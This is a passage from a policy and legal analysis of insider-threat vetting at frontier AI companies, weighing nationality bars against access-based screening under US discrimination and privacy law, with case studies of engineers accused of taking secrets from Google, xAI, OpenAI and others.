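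Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. These appointments show that the companies take espionage seriously, but they are weak evidence of how carefully either company vets ordinary researchers.

A scheme based on access ought to check executives first, because they know more about a company's plans than almost anybody. Consultants train some executives to recognise spies who pose as chance acquaintances at a gym or coffee shop. But Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" over how executives behave. Aernout Reijmer, formerly head of security at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk that a spy will target an executive.

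OpenAI's critics have complained mostly about what staff could see, and much less about hiring. Some raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a few concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about these concerns. Three people told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated "sandboxes" where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI says it now does.

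In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. After the October arrest, researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information (*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026).

### The government's offer of help

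President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026, a week before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared intelligence about threats, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres.

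The deadline was 3 October, and by early December there was no public sign that any agency was helping an AI company vet its staff. Some may be doing so quietly, since neither side would want to reveal whom it was checking. But the words "may include" also allowed the agencies to meet the deadline without vetting anyone. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) calls the effort voluntary, and Trump did not say what officials would check or whether a company would have to follow their advice.

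Under the arrangement Just Security hopes for, officials would examine an employee and send the company only a recommendation. The government would keep the evidence. This could ease a conflict with California's background-check law, which entitles job candidates to see some reports about them. Officials could also draw on intelligence that no company has.

The disadvantage is that neither the company nor the employee could easily challenge a recommendation whose reasons they had not seen. A contractor's employee who loses a clearance can at least appeal. In the same memorandum, Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, so a company that relies on federal business might not feel entirely free to refuse.

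### Schemes in Britain and the Netherlands

Two European governments have looked at screening researchers individually, mainly to protect universities. Britain has run the Academic Technology Approval Scheme since 2007 and extended it from postgraduate students to researchers in 2021. Foreigners who want a visa for advanced work in certain sensitive subjects must first get a certificate from the Foreign Office. Officials review the proposed research and the applicant's background and funding. Each certificate covers particular research, so someone who changes subject may need another.

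The scheme is based on access in that respect, but it also depends on nationality. British citizens and citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries do not need a certificate. The scheme also checks researchers only before they arrive and does not keep reviewing what they do in the laboratory.

In 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law for consultation that would screen researchers and master's students before they worked with sensitive technology. Dutch citizens would go through the same check as everyone else. This comes closer to vetting by access, but it means checking far more people, most of whom pose no risk. It was also still a proposal, whereas Britain has years of experience with its narrower scheme. Neither scheme was designed for a company whose staff already have the secrets.

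### When "foreign contacts" means nationality

A contacts test can turn into a nationality test if the company counts the wrong contacts. Section 126.18 lists continuing contact with "nationals" of a restricted country, and almost every Chinese citizen abroad has a parent, a cousin or an old classmate in China. Suppose a company has 500 staff in sensitive roles, 100 of them Chinese citizens, and that 95 of those 100 regularly call someone in China, as do 20 of the other 400. If the company counted every call, it would flag 95 per cent of its Chinese staff and 5 per cent of everyone else.

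The State Department's assurances about family ties suggest a narrower reading of "substantive contact". But DDTC, the department's arms-export office, calls it "a discretionary standard", and an employer that risks prosecution has reason to be cautious. The presumption of risk makes this worse, because refusing is the easiest course in a doubtful case.

Section 126.18 also depends partly on nationality. Subject to some conditions, it separately exempts staff who hold only the nationality of a NATO or European Union country, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. The department's first choice was still to sort people by nationality, and it added contact screening for employers whose domestic laws prevent them from using that exemption.

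Even so, the two kinds of test affect people differently. A Chinese citizen can explain a trip or end a consulting contract, but she cannot change her birthplace. A contacts test can also catch a Canadian who takes undisclosed money from a company in Shanghai, while a bar on Chinese citizens would miss him. The two tests differ most when the company asks everyone the same questions and concentrates on conduct, such as hidden payments, undeclared jobs or meetings with foreign officials.

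That narrower test leaves out pressure on relatives in China, the danger that most worries supporters of a nationality bar. Checking for such relatives will mostly flag Chinese staff, but without that check a company will miss engineers exposed to this pressure. A company could ask whether an engineer would report a threat, but it would be guessing at what she would do.

A company can avoid much of this problem with model weights by making sure that no one person can copy them. With methods, a manager still has to decide whether to keep an engineer off a project because her mother lives in Wuhan.

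## The civil-rights case against nationality screening, and what the law permits

Asian American civil-rights groups would say that keeping an engineer off a project because her mother lives in Wuhan punishes her for something she did not do and cannot change, though her manager may consider it ordinary caution. It may also be illegal, depending on her immigration status and on whether the company or the government made the decision.

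The Asian American Scholar Forum, which represents researchers, and Asian Americans Advancing Justice campaigned against the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Their arguments were mostly about universities and government laboratories, but they apply just as well to AI companies.

Opponents of nationality screening start from the principle that birthplace is not evidence. Knowing where someone was born does not tell an investigator whether she copies files or takes secret payments, so they argue that a rule based on birthplace falls almost entirely on innocent people. Suppose a company bars 100 Chinese citizens from sensitive work, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying it, as the earlier examples assumed. There is about a 90 per cent chance that all 100 are honest. If each were ten times as likely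 to betray the company, the bar would probably exclude at least one traitor, along with about 99 honest people. Supporters of a bar can answer that a stolen model would do more harm than stalling 99 careers. US discrimination law mostly forbids employers to act on that reasoning.

The groups also argue that suspicion of a country's citizens spreads to everyone with the same ancestry. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, about two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and held them in camps. General John DeWitt, who ran the removal, later told a congressional committee that citizenship made no difference. Today's proposals are far milder, and the GATE Act exempts citizens, but the worry about relatives in China also applies to Chinese Americans.

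People can also lose their positions without proof of wrongdoing. In 2014 federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American who forecast floods for the National Weather Service, and accused her of illegally using a government database and lying about it. Prosecutors dropped the case before trial, but the Weather Service fired her anyway. The government settled with her in 2022. Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University and also a naturalised American, lost his post as head of his department in 2015 after prosecutors accused him of sending China the design of a restricted device. They dropped the charges when other scientists explained that the drawings showed something else.

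Neither case involved a nationality bar, and a bar that exempted citizens would not have affected either scientist. Officials went wrong by misreading the scientists' contacts and documents. The cases are evidence that suspicion spreads to citizens, but they also count against careless vetting of people's contacts, which civil-rights groups might otherwise prefer to a bar.

The OpenAI engineer arrested in October has been charged but not convicted. His lawyer described him as an ambitious immigrant, according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*. Even if a jury convicts him, his conviction would not be evidence against another Saudi engineer.

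Some people who want much tougher action against Chinese espionage accept part of the civil-rights case. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said that any new law should target China's party-state and not the Chinese people, because Chinese nationals are "often the first victims of this system". He proposed making it a crime to knowingly take money from foreign organisations that the government had designated as fronts for economic espionage. An employer could then dismiss someone of any nationality for taking the money. He also wanted researchers under pressure from Beijing to be able to report it and receive protection.

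### Title VII and citizenship rules

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers assignments as well as hiring and dismissal. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who challenges a transfer has to show only that it caused some harm, even if the harm was not serious. A company that kept a Chinese-born engineer on full pay but took away her access to model weights because of her birthplace could therefore still lose a discrimination case.

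In 1969 Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen with a green card, applied to be a seamstress at a Texas clothing factory that hired only American citizens. More than 96 per cent of the factory's workers had Mexican ancestry, so the company plainly was not excluding people of Mexican origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) the Supreme Court ruled that "national origin" means the country where a person was born or her ancestors came from, so a rule against hiring noncitizens does not, by itself, violate Title VII.

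The Court also warned that an employer would break the law by hiring foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background while rejecting those of Mexican ancestry, or by using a citizenship rule as a cover for excluding an ethnic group. An AI company that closed its most sensitive jobs to all foreigners would therefore have a reasonable defence under *Espinoza*, but one that excluded Chinese citizens while employing British ones would be at much greater legal risk. Most supporters of a bar want something closer to the second policy.

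Title VII has a national-security exception, which applies when a government security programme, under a statute or executive order, sets a requirement for a job and the person does not meet it. A company's own fear of Chinese espionage is not enough. Employers can also sometimes defend a national-origin rule as a genuine requirement of the job, but courts read that defence narrowly, and it does not apply to race.

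Title VII can also apply to a rule that never mentions national origin. For example, an employee could challenge a contacts test that counted every call to China, because it would flag nearly all of a company's Chinese staff and few others. The company would then have to show that the job required the test. Even then, the employee could win by proposing a narrower test that protected the company equally well, such as asking about contact with foreign officials. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give cases of this kind low priority, but employees can still bring them.

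### The Immigration and Nationality Act

In 1986 Congress introduced penalties for employers who hired people without permission to work, and combined them with a ban on treating legal workers worse because of their citizenship, as Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* recounts. The ban, section 1324b of Title 8, applies to employers with more than three staff and covers hiring, recruitment for a fee and dismissal. It apparently does not cover moving someone to other work.

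The ban on citizenship-status discrimination protects only some workers. The U.S. Code (2020) lists American citizens and nationals, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum. It leaves out people on work visas, so a company that rejects all of them does not violate this ban.

Green-card holders lose their protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of first becoming eligible. Most people become eligible after five years with a green card, so a Chinese engineer who has had one for seven years and never applied would not be covered. She may have good reasons for not applying, since she would lose her Chinese citizenship by becoming American.

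The law also lets a company discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the Attorney General decides that doing so is essential for doing business with the government. A company may also choose a citizen over a foreigner when the two are equally qualified. This exception is of little use to a company hiring specialists, because two researchers rarely have the same skills.

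A request from an official is not on the list. If a Commerce Department employee called a company and urged it to keep foreigners away from a model, the company could not cite the call as a legal requirement. The same probably goes for advice under the June 2026 memorandum, in which President Trump offered "willing" companies help with vetting. A company that followed such advice could say it acted on a specific security concern rather than on citizenship, but it would have to prove that without seeing the government's evidence.

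Workers complain to a special office in the Justice Department, normally within 180 days of the alleged discrimination. The department's administrative judges can order the employer to hire them and give them back pay for up to two years before the complaint. National-origin claims against larger employers go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

### Section 1981 and California law

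Section 1981, an older law that Congress passed after the Civil War, gives visa holders more protection. It grants everyone in the country the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The Supreme Court has read it to forbid discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. Courts disagree about whether it also forbids private employers from rejecting people because they are not citizens, but courts in California have generally allowed such claims.

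In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that American citizens can also sue under Section 1981 if an employer discriminates against them because of their citizenship. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalised citizen, had accused Meta of passing him over for visa holders it could pay less. Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 a person even for the largest employers, but Section 1981 has no cap.

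California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also forbids discrimination by race, ancestry and national origin, and it does not cap damages. Its exception for security regulations set by the federal or state government again would not cover a company acting alone. State regulations also bar employers from discriminating by immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it. These rules apply to much of the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

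### General Motors and SpaceX

Many employers have broken these laws while trying to obey the export rules. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet first issued in 2023, explains that the usual mistake is to advertise a job for "US citizens only" because the work involves controlled technology. The export rules limit the sharing of information but do not regulate hiring. Such an advertisement also excludes green-card holders and refugees, who need no licence.

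The department also tells employers to check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, to explain why they are asking, and to keep the check separate from Form I-9, which they use to confirm that a new hire may legally work. Staff can choose which documents to show for the I-9, and these often do not reveal their immigration status. A company that had to cut off its foreign persons overnight, as Anthropic did on 12 June 2026, should therefore identify them from a separate record made in advance, not from those documents.

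General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the carmaker's export checks required green-card holders to produce a valid foreign passport before they could start work. The company had also merged those checks with the I-9 process. The law firm Pillsbury complained that the department's expectations could make it harder for companies to protect sensitive technology. Pillsbury was right about the paperwork, but General Motors could have met its export duties without the passports, because green-card holders did not need a licence.

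The Justice Department brought a far bigger case against SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in August 2023. It alleged that from 2018 to 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them. The company had wrongly said that export rules allowed it to employ only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

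No court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. In November 2023 a federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings (JURIST, *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX*, 2023). SpaceX had argued that the department's administrative judges were probably unconstitutional, and the case then stalled for more than a year (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped*, 2025). In early 2025 the Trump administration dropped the case "with prejudice", which means the government cannot bring it again (Fox 4, *Dept. of Justice wants to drop lawsuit against Elon Musk's SpaceX*).

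The SpaceX case gives AI companies little reassurance. The 1986 law has not changed, and SpaceX won its injunction with an argument about administrative judges, not export rules. The same argument could delay other claims under the law, though, because individual workers have to bring them before the same judges.

Lawyers at Torres Trade Law warn that hiring only "US persons", meaning anyone the export rules do not treat as foreign, could still breach Title VII, immigration law and state law. A company can lower its export risk more safely by identifying which jobs involve controlled technology and applying for licences for those jobs.

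### What enforcers want in 2026

Federal enforcers have turned their attention to companies that favour foreign workers. In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle claims that they had preferred visa holders to American workers. The case concerned green-card sponsorship, which requires a company to advertise the job and show that it could not find a qualified American.

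According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, asked for paper applications by mail, and advertised on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer than ten jobs. HR Dive reports that the companies denied the allegations.

It was the thirteenth settlement since the department revived its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, agreed in October to pay $5 million over similar claims (Noble, 2026, *DOJ Scores $5 Million Settlement With Instacart Over Alleged Bias*). The legal theory predates this administration, but the department now calls such cases a top priority. Facebook settled a case about green-card recruitment for about $14 million in 2021.

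The EEOC has also moved in this direction, issuing guidance in November 2025 on bias against American workers. *EEOC Warns Employers of Anti-American Bias in New Guidance* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) connects the guidance to a campaign by the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the commission now describes "preferring foreign workers, including workers with a particular visa status, over American workers" as national-origin discrimination. That fits poorly with *Espinoza*, since visa status is not a place of birth, and courts may not accept it in every case.

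A frontier company that quietly hired fewer visa holders would therefore face little risk of federal enforcement in 2026, and might even reduce that risk. Employees and California's civil-rights agency could still sue. Employees generally have four years to sue under Section 1981, so a decision made under this administration could reach a court under the next one.

Chinese-born Americans are American workers, so if a company rejected a naturalised engineer because she was born in China, her complaint would fall within the enforcers' stated priorities. None of the settlements described here concerned someone like her.

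### When the government makes the rule

A company under a federal order can argue that the law required it to discriminate. An export order like the June letter to Anthropic probably qualifies, since the Commerce Department issued it under its regulations. This defense covers only what the order requires, so a company cannot use an order about access to one model to refuse a foreigner a job on the sales team.

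The excluded employee then has to challenge the government, which is harder. For clearances, the main obstacle is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then removed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's judgement about whether he was a security risk. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who will misuse secrets is a job for the executive branch.

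Lower courts have extended that reasoning to discrimination cases. An engineer who believes officials refused her a clearance because she was born in China generally cannot use Title VII to make a judge re-examine the decision. Executive Order 12968, which governs clearances, forbids discrimination by national origin, as a nominee noted in a written answer to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), but it creates no right she could enforce in court.

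Courts can still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe*, also decided in 1988, the Court let a man whom the CIA had dismissed for being gay argue that the agency had violated the Constitution, though he could not challenge its judgement under the ordinary statutes. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), it sided with an engineer at a private defence contractor who had lost his clearance, and then his job, on the evidence of informants he could not question, because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower set up hearings for contractors' staff the following year.

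A bar on foreigners would be easier for the government to defend. The Constitution protects foreigners in the United States, but courts usually accept federal distinctions between citizens and foreigners that have a reasonable basis. They have also accepted some distinctions between nationalities. In 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, an appeals court upheld a rule that singled out Iranian students for immigration checks.

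Whether a nationality rule is lawful can depend on which part of the government imposes it. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), five Chinese green-card holders challenged a rule that kept foreigners out of most federal jobs. The Supreme Court struck it down because the Civil Service Commission, which handled federal hiring, had no responsibility for immigration or foreign policy. The Court suggested that Congress or the President might lawfully impose the same rule, and President Ford promptly did so. The Commerce Department has a stronger claim to impose nationality limits than the Commission had, because Congress gave it power over exports for reasons of foreign policy and national security.

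Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the usual court review. An employee could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers, as Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech did in June, or had violated the Constitution.

A rule aimed at ancestry would be much harder to defend in court. Courts apply their strictest test when the government sorts citizens by race or ethnic origin, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that naturalised citizens have nearly all the rights of native-born citizens. Courts would almost certainly strike down an order that barred Chinese-born Americans from working at AI companies.

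### One engineer with three statuses

Suppose Lin, an engineer and Chinese citizen, applies to a frontier AI company in San Francisco for a job that involves handling model weights. She is the best candidate, but the company rejects her. Her legal position depends on her immigration status and on whether the company acted on its own initiative.

| Lin's status | The company acts alone | The company obeys a federal order |
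|---|---|---|
| Work visa | No citizenship claim under the 1986 law; good claims elsewhere if the company singled out Chinese people | The company is mostly safe; her claim against the government is weak |
| Green card | Also has a claim under the 1986 law, unless she missed the deadline to apply for citizenship | An order on foreign persons does not cover her; an order on all Chinese nationals does |
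| Naturalised citizen | Strong claims under every law | Export orders do not cover her; a clearance refusal could still exclude her |

If Lin is on a work visa, her case depends on why the company rejected her. If it rejects everyone who needs a visa, *Espinoza* protects it under Title VII, and she would have to rely on Section 1981 or California law. A company may also normally refuse to sponsor any visas. But if it sponsors Canadians and rejects Lin because she is Chinese, she has a good national-origin claim.

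If the Commerce Department required a licence to show those weights to any foreign person, the company would have to keep her away from them until it got one. It could then probably lawfully reject her for this post, because she could not do the work, but refusing to consider her for a post that did not involve the weights would be harder to defend.

Once Lin gets a green card in 2028, the company can no longer reserve the post for citizens unless the law or a government contract requires it. She will lose that protection, probably in late 2033, if she doesn't apply for citizenship when she first can. The licence order also stops covering her when she gets the green card, so a company that rejected her because of it would repeat SpaceX's alleged mistake.

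If Congress instead barred all Chinese nationals, including green-card holders, from handling model weights, the company would have to comply, and Lin could challenge the ban only by suing the government. She could argue that Congress had no sound reason to exclude permanent residents, but she would probably lose.

In 2034 Lin becomes a U.S. citizen. If the company decides on its own to reject her because of her birthplace, that is clearly national-origin discrimination. It also cannot reject her because of her prior immigration status, since the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* counts that as part of her citizenship status.

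If the government requires a clearance for the post, however, officials can refuse her first application because her mother lives in Wuhan. She can appeal within the government, but under *Egan* she can go to court only if she has evidence that officials violated the Constitution.

### California's background-check law

Privacy law also limits how a company can vet people individually. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. California generally prohibits employers from demanding social-media passwords, and lets them run credit checks only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. So a company could probably run a credit check on someone who handles model weights, but not on its receptionist.

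The main dispute is over California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing what the investigation will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Lyons told the Senate that these requirements in effect prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy who read the assessment would learn what investigators knew and perhaps how they found it out.

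Lyons asked Congress to override the law for technology companies. The difficulty he identified is real, but "prevents" is too strong, because ICRAA does not forbid any check. It places few limits on investigations by a company's own staff, and it does not require advance disclosure when an employer already suspects misconduct. It mainly affects routine screening by outside firms of people who are not under suspicion. Small companies depend on those firms, while OpenAI and Anthropic are already hiring their own investigators.

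Overriding ICRAA would not be enough to keep the reports secret, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of an outside firm's report before using it to reject her. Congress has exempted federal agencies from some of these duties in national-security investigations, and would have to write a similar exemption for companies.

People can often discover a mistake only by seeing a copy of the report. Mistakes are likely with Chinese names because roughly a fifth of China's population has the surname Wang, Li or Zhang, and names that differ in Chinese characters often look identical in English. Without a copy, an engineer whom an investigator confused with an army researcher of the same name would never know why she had lost the job. She would also find it hard to prove discrimination, since the report might be her best evidence.

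The effect of an override therefore depends largely on how many people it would cover. Lyons wants companies "particularly in the tech sector" to have federal authority to check their employees for foreign influence, and wants mandatory assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, which would include most research universities. Just Security suggests a much narrower override, in which Congress would set aside only the procedural rules that obstruct vetting, only for defined sensitive AI jobs, and keep the other protections.

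Even the narrow version would need something to replace the right to a copy of the report. The clearance system offers a model, because officials who deny a clearance must normally give written reasons, in as much detail as national security allows. If Congress removed the right to see the report without replacing it, an engineer rejected by an AI company could learn less about the reasons than someone denied a top-secret clearance.

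## Whether nationality or vetting would have identified known insiders

Three engineers at frontier AI companies have faced detailed public accusations of taking their employers' secrets. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying its files before leaving for a rival. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, is awaiting trial on charges of secretly recording conversations.

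Supporters of a nationality bar can fairly point out that none of the three is known to be an American citizen. But no verdict that still stands links any of them to a foreign government, and Ding and Alfozan had green cards, so some of the rules lawmakers have proposed would not have covered them.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

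According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer with a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. They also said that an intern swiped his badge while he was in China, making it look as if he was at the office.

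In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. Prosecutors had cited Ding's application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after copying the files. Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never linked Ding's later plans to the theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. He wrote in his ruling that nothing at trial had linked the people Ding worked with in China to the state, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

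On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, along with an investor in it and three linked firms.

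So far, the courts have established that a man building a business in China stole documents from Google, but not that he stole them for the Chinese state. Google's loss is the same either way, so the ruling bears more on the argument that Beijing compels its citizens to spy. The prosecutors themselves describe an ambitious engineer courting investors, and they mention no threats to him or his relatives.

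The deemed-export rule did not apply to Ding when he took the files, because it does not count green-card holders as foreign persons. If he was on a work visa from 2019 to 2021, Google would have needed a licence to show him any technology controlled for China, but that requirement would have ended when he got his green card. The export rules still forbid anyone, American or not, to send controlled technology to China without a licence, but this does not help an employer decide whom to trust.

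A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing either, since his known dealings with Chinese companies began three years later. Monitoring engineers' outside businesses had a better chance, and might have found him while he was still employed. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding "advertised Google's software in China" more blatantly than other people accused of similar thefts.

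### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI sued Li in August 2025, and most of what is public about his conduct comes from that lawsuit. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) describes him as a Chinese national with a Stanford doctorate who was one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok model. He collected roughly $7 million, at least partly by cashing in company shares. On the day the last of the money became available, xAI alleges, he copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also says that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document.

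In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI had induced Li to take xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether Li had copied the files.

The company that supposedly stood to gain was American, and the reported allegations do not involve China. A bar on Chinese nationals would have kept Li out of xAI, but an American engineer with the same job offer and laptop could have done everything xAI accuses him of.

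It is unclear whether Li had a green card. If he was on a work visa, xAI might have needed a licence to show him controlled technology, but most AI methods were not on the control list.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan got his green card in 2020, and OpenAI hired him in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man* reports that he had no authority to enter the room, that cameras had recorded him near it around the time someone planted the device, and that a new camera later allegedly recorded him checking behind the television.

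More evidence has emerged since his arrest, but prosecutors have not broadened the charge. The indictment of 27 October accuses him of intercepting conversations, not of stealing trade secrets or spying, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

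Prosecutors made more serious allegations in a court filing on 23 November, according to *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". They had also found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. Prosecutors wrote that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government over the same period.

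Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond the next day. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers say he has no covert ties to its government. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay.

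A review of foreign contacts would almost certainly have flagged the Saudi engineer at OpenAI, because he did not hide his Saudi connections. His online profile listed him as a partner in a Riyadh venture capital firm. On an Arabic podcast, he talked about eventually returning home and setting up a group of Saudi professionals to advise companies there. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and that Saudi Arabia's communications minister attended a round table he hosted in September.

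It is harder to say what OpenAI should have done with that information. Many immigrant engineers keep business ties at home, and OpenAI itself was meeting officials from the same ministry. Refusing to hire him over those ties would have meant refusing many honest applicants with similar ones.

Limits on access did not keep the recorder out either, since the man accused of installing it was already forbidden to use the room. A routine search found the device about two days after prosecutors say he installed it, but they also say he had been recording meetings for about three weeks.

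### Six cases against four rules

Three cases are too few to compare the rules, and only one has ended in a conviction. The comparison is more useful with three more people who took information from other American companies or are accused of doing so.

Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and that a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. According to his plea agreement, he had applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programmes while working for American technology companies.

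The other two worked at Twitter, where Saudi officials wanted private information about users. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a media partnerships manager, of acting as a Saudi agent (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*). Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, but he had left for Saudi Arabia. Abouammo was an American citizen and Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen, according to an account republished by Brewminate (2026).

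| Person | Nationality bar | Security clearance | Export licence | Vetting by access and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (convicted of theft) | Excludes him only if it covers green-card holders | Excludes him as a foreigner | Not required when he took the files | Probably nothing to find when Google hired him; monitoring might have found his outside companies |
| Li (sued; theft unproven) | Excludes him, unless he had a green card and the rule exempts those | Excludes him as a foreigner | Required only if he was on a visa and the technology was controlled | No known foreign tie to flag; monitoring might have caught the copying |
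| Alfozan (awaiting trial) | Excludes him only if it covers Saudis and green-card holders | Excludes him as a foreigner | Not required | Flags his open Saudi ties |
| Gong (pleaded guilty) | Does not cover him | He could apply | Not required | Flags him if he admits to the talent programmes or someone finds out |
| Abouammo (convicted) | Does not cover him | He could apply | Not required | Might flag his payments from a Saudi official once they began |
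| Alzabarah (charged, never tried) | Excludes him only if it covers Saudis | Excludes him as a foreigner | Not required, since user data is not controlled technology | Unclear |

If AI companies had followed the GATE Act, it would have excluded at most one of these six people. The act exempts citizens and green-card holders and does not list Saudi Arabia, so it could have covered only Li. A bar on all foreigners, including permanent residents, would have excluded four.

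Licensing does about as badly as the GATE Act at identifying known insiders. Congress designed it to control which countries get which technology, not to catch thieves. Its supporters can say this in its defense, but it is also a reason not to rely on licensing against insiders.

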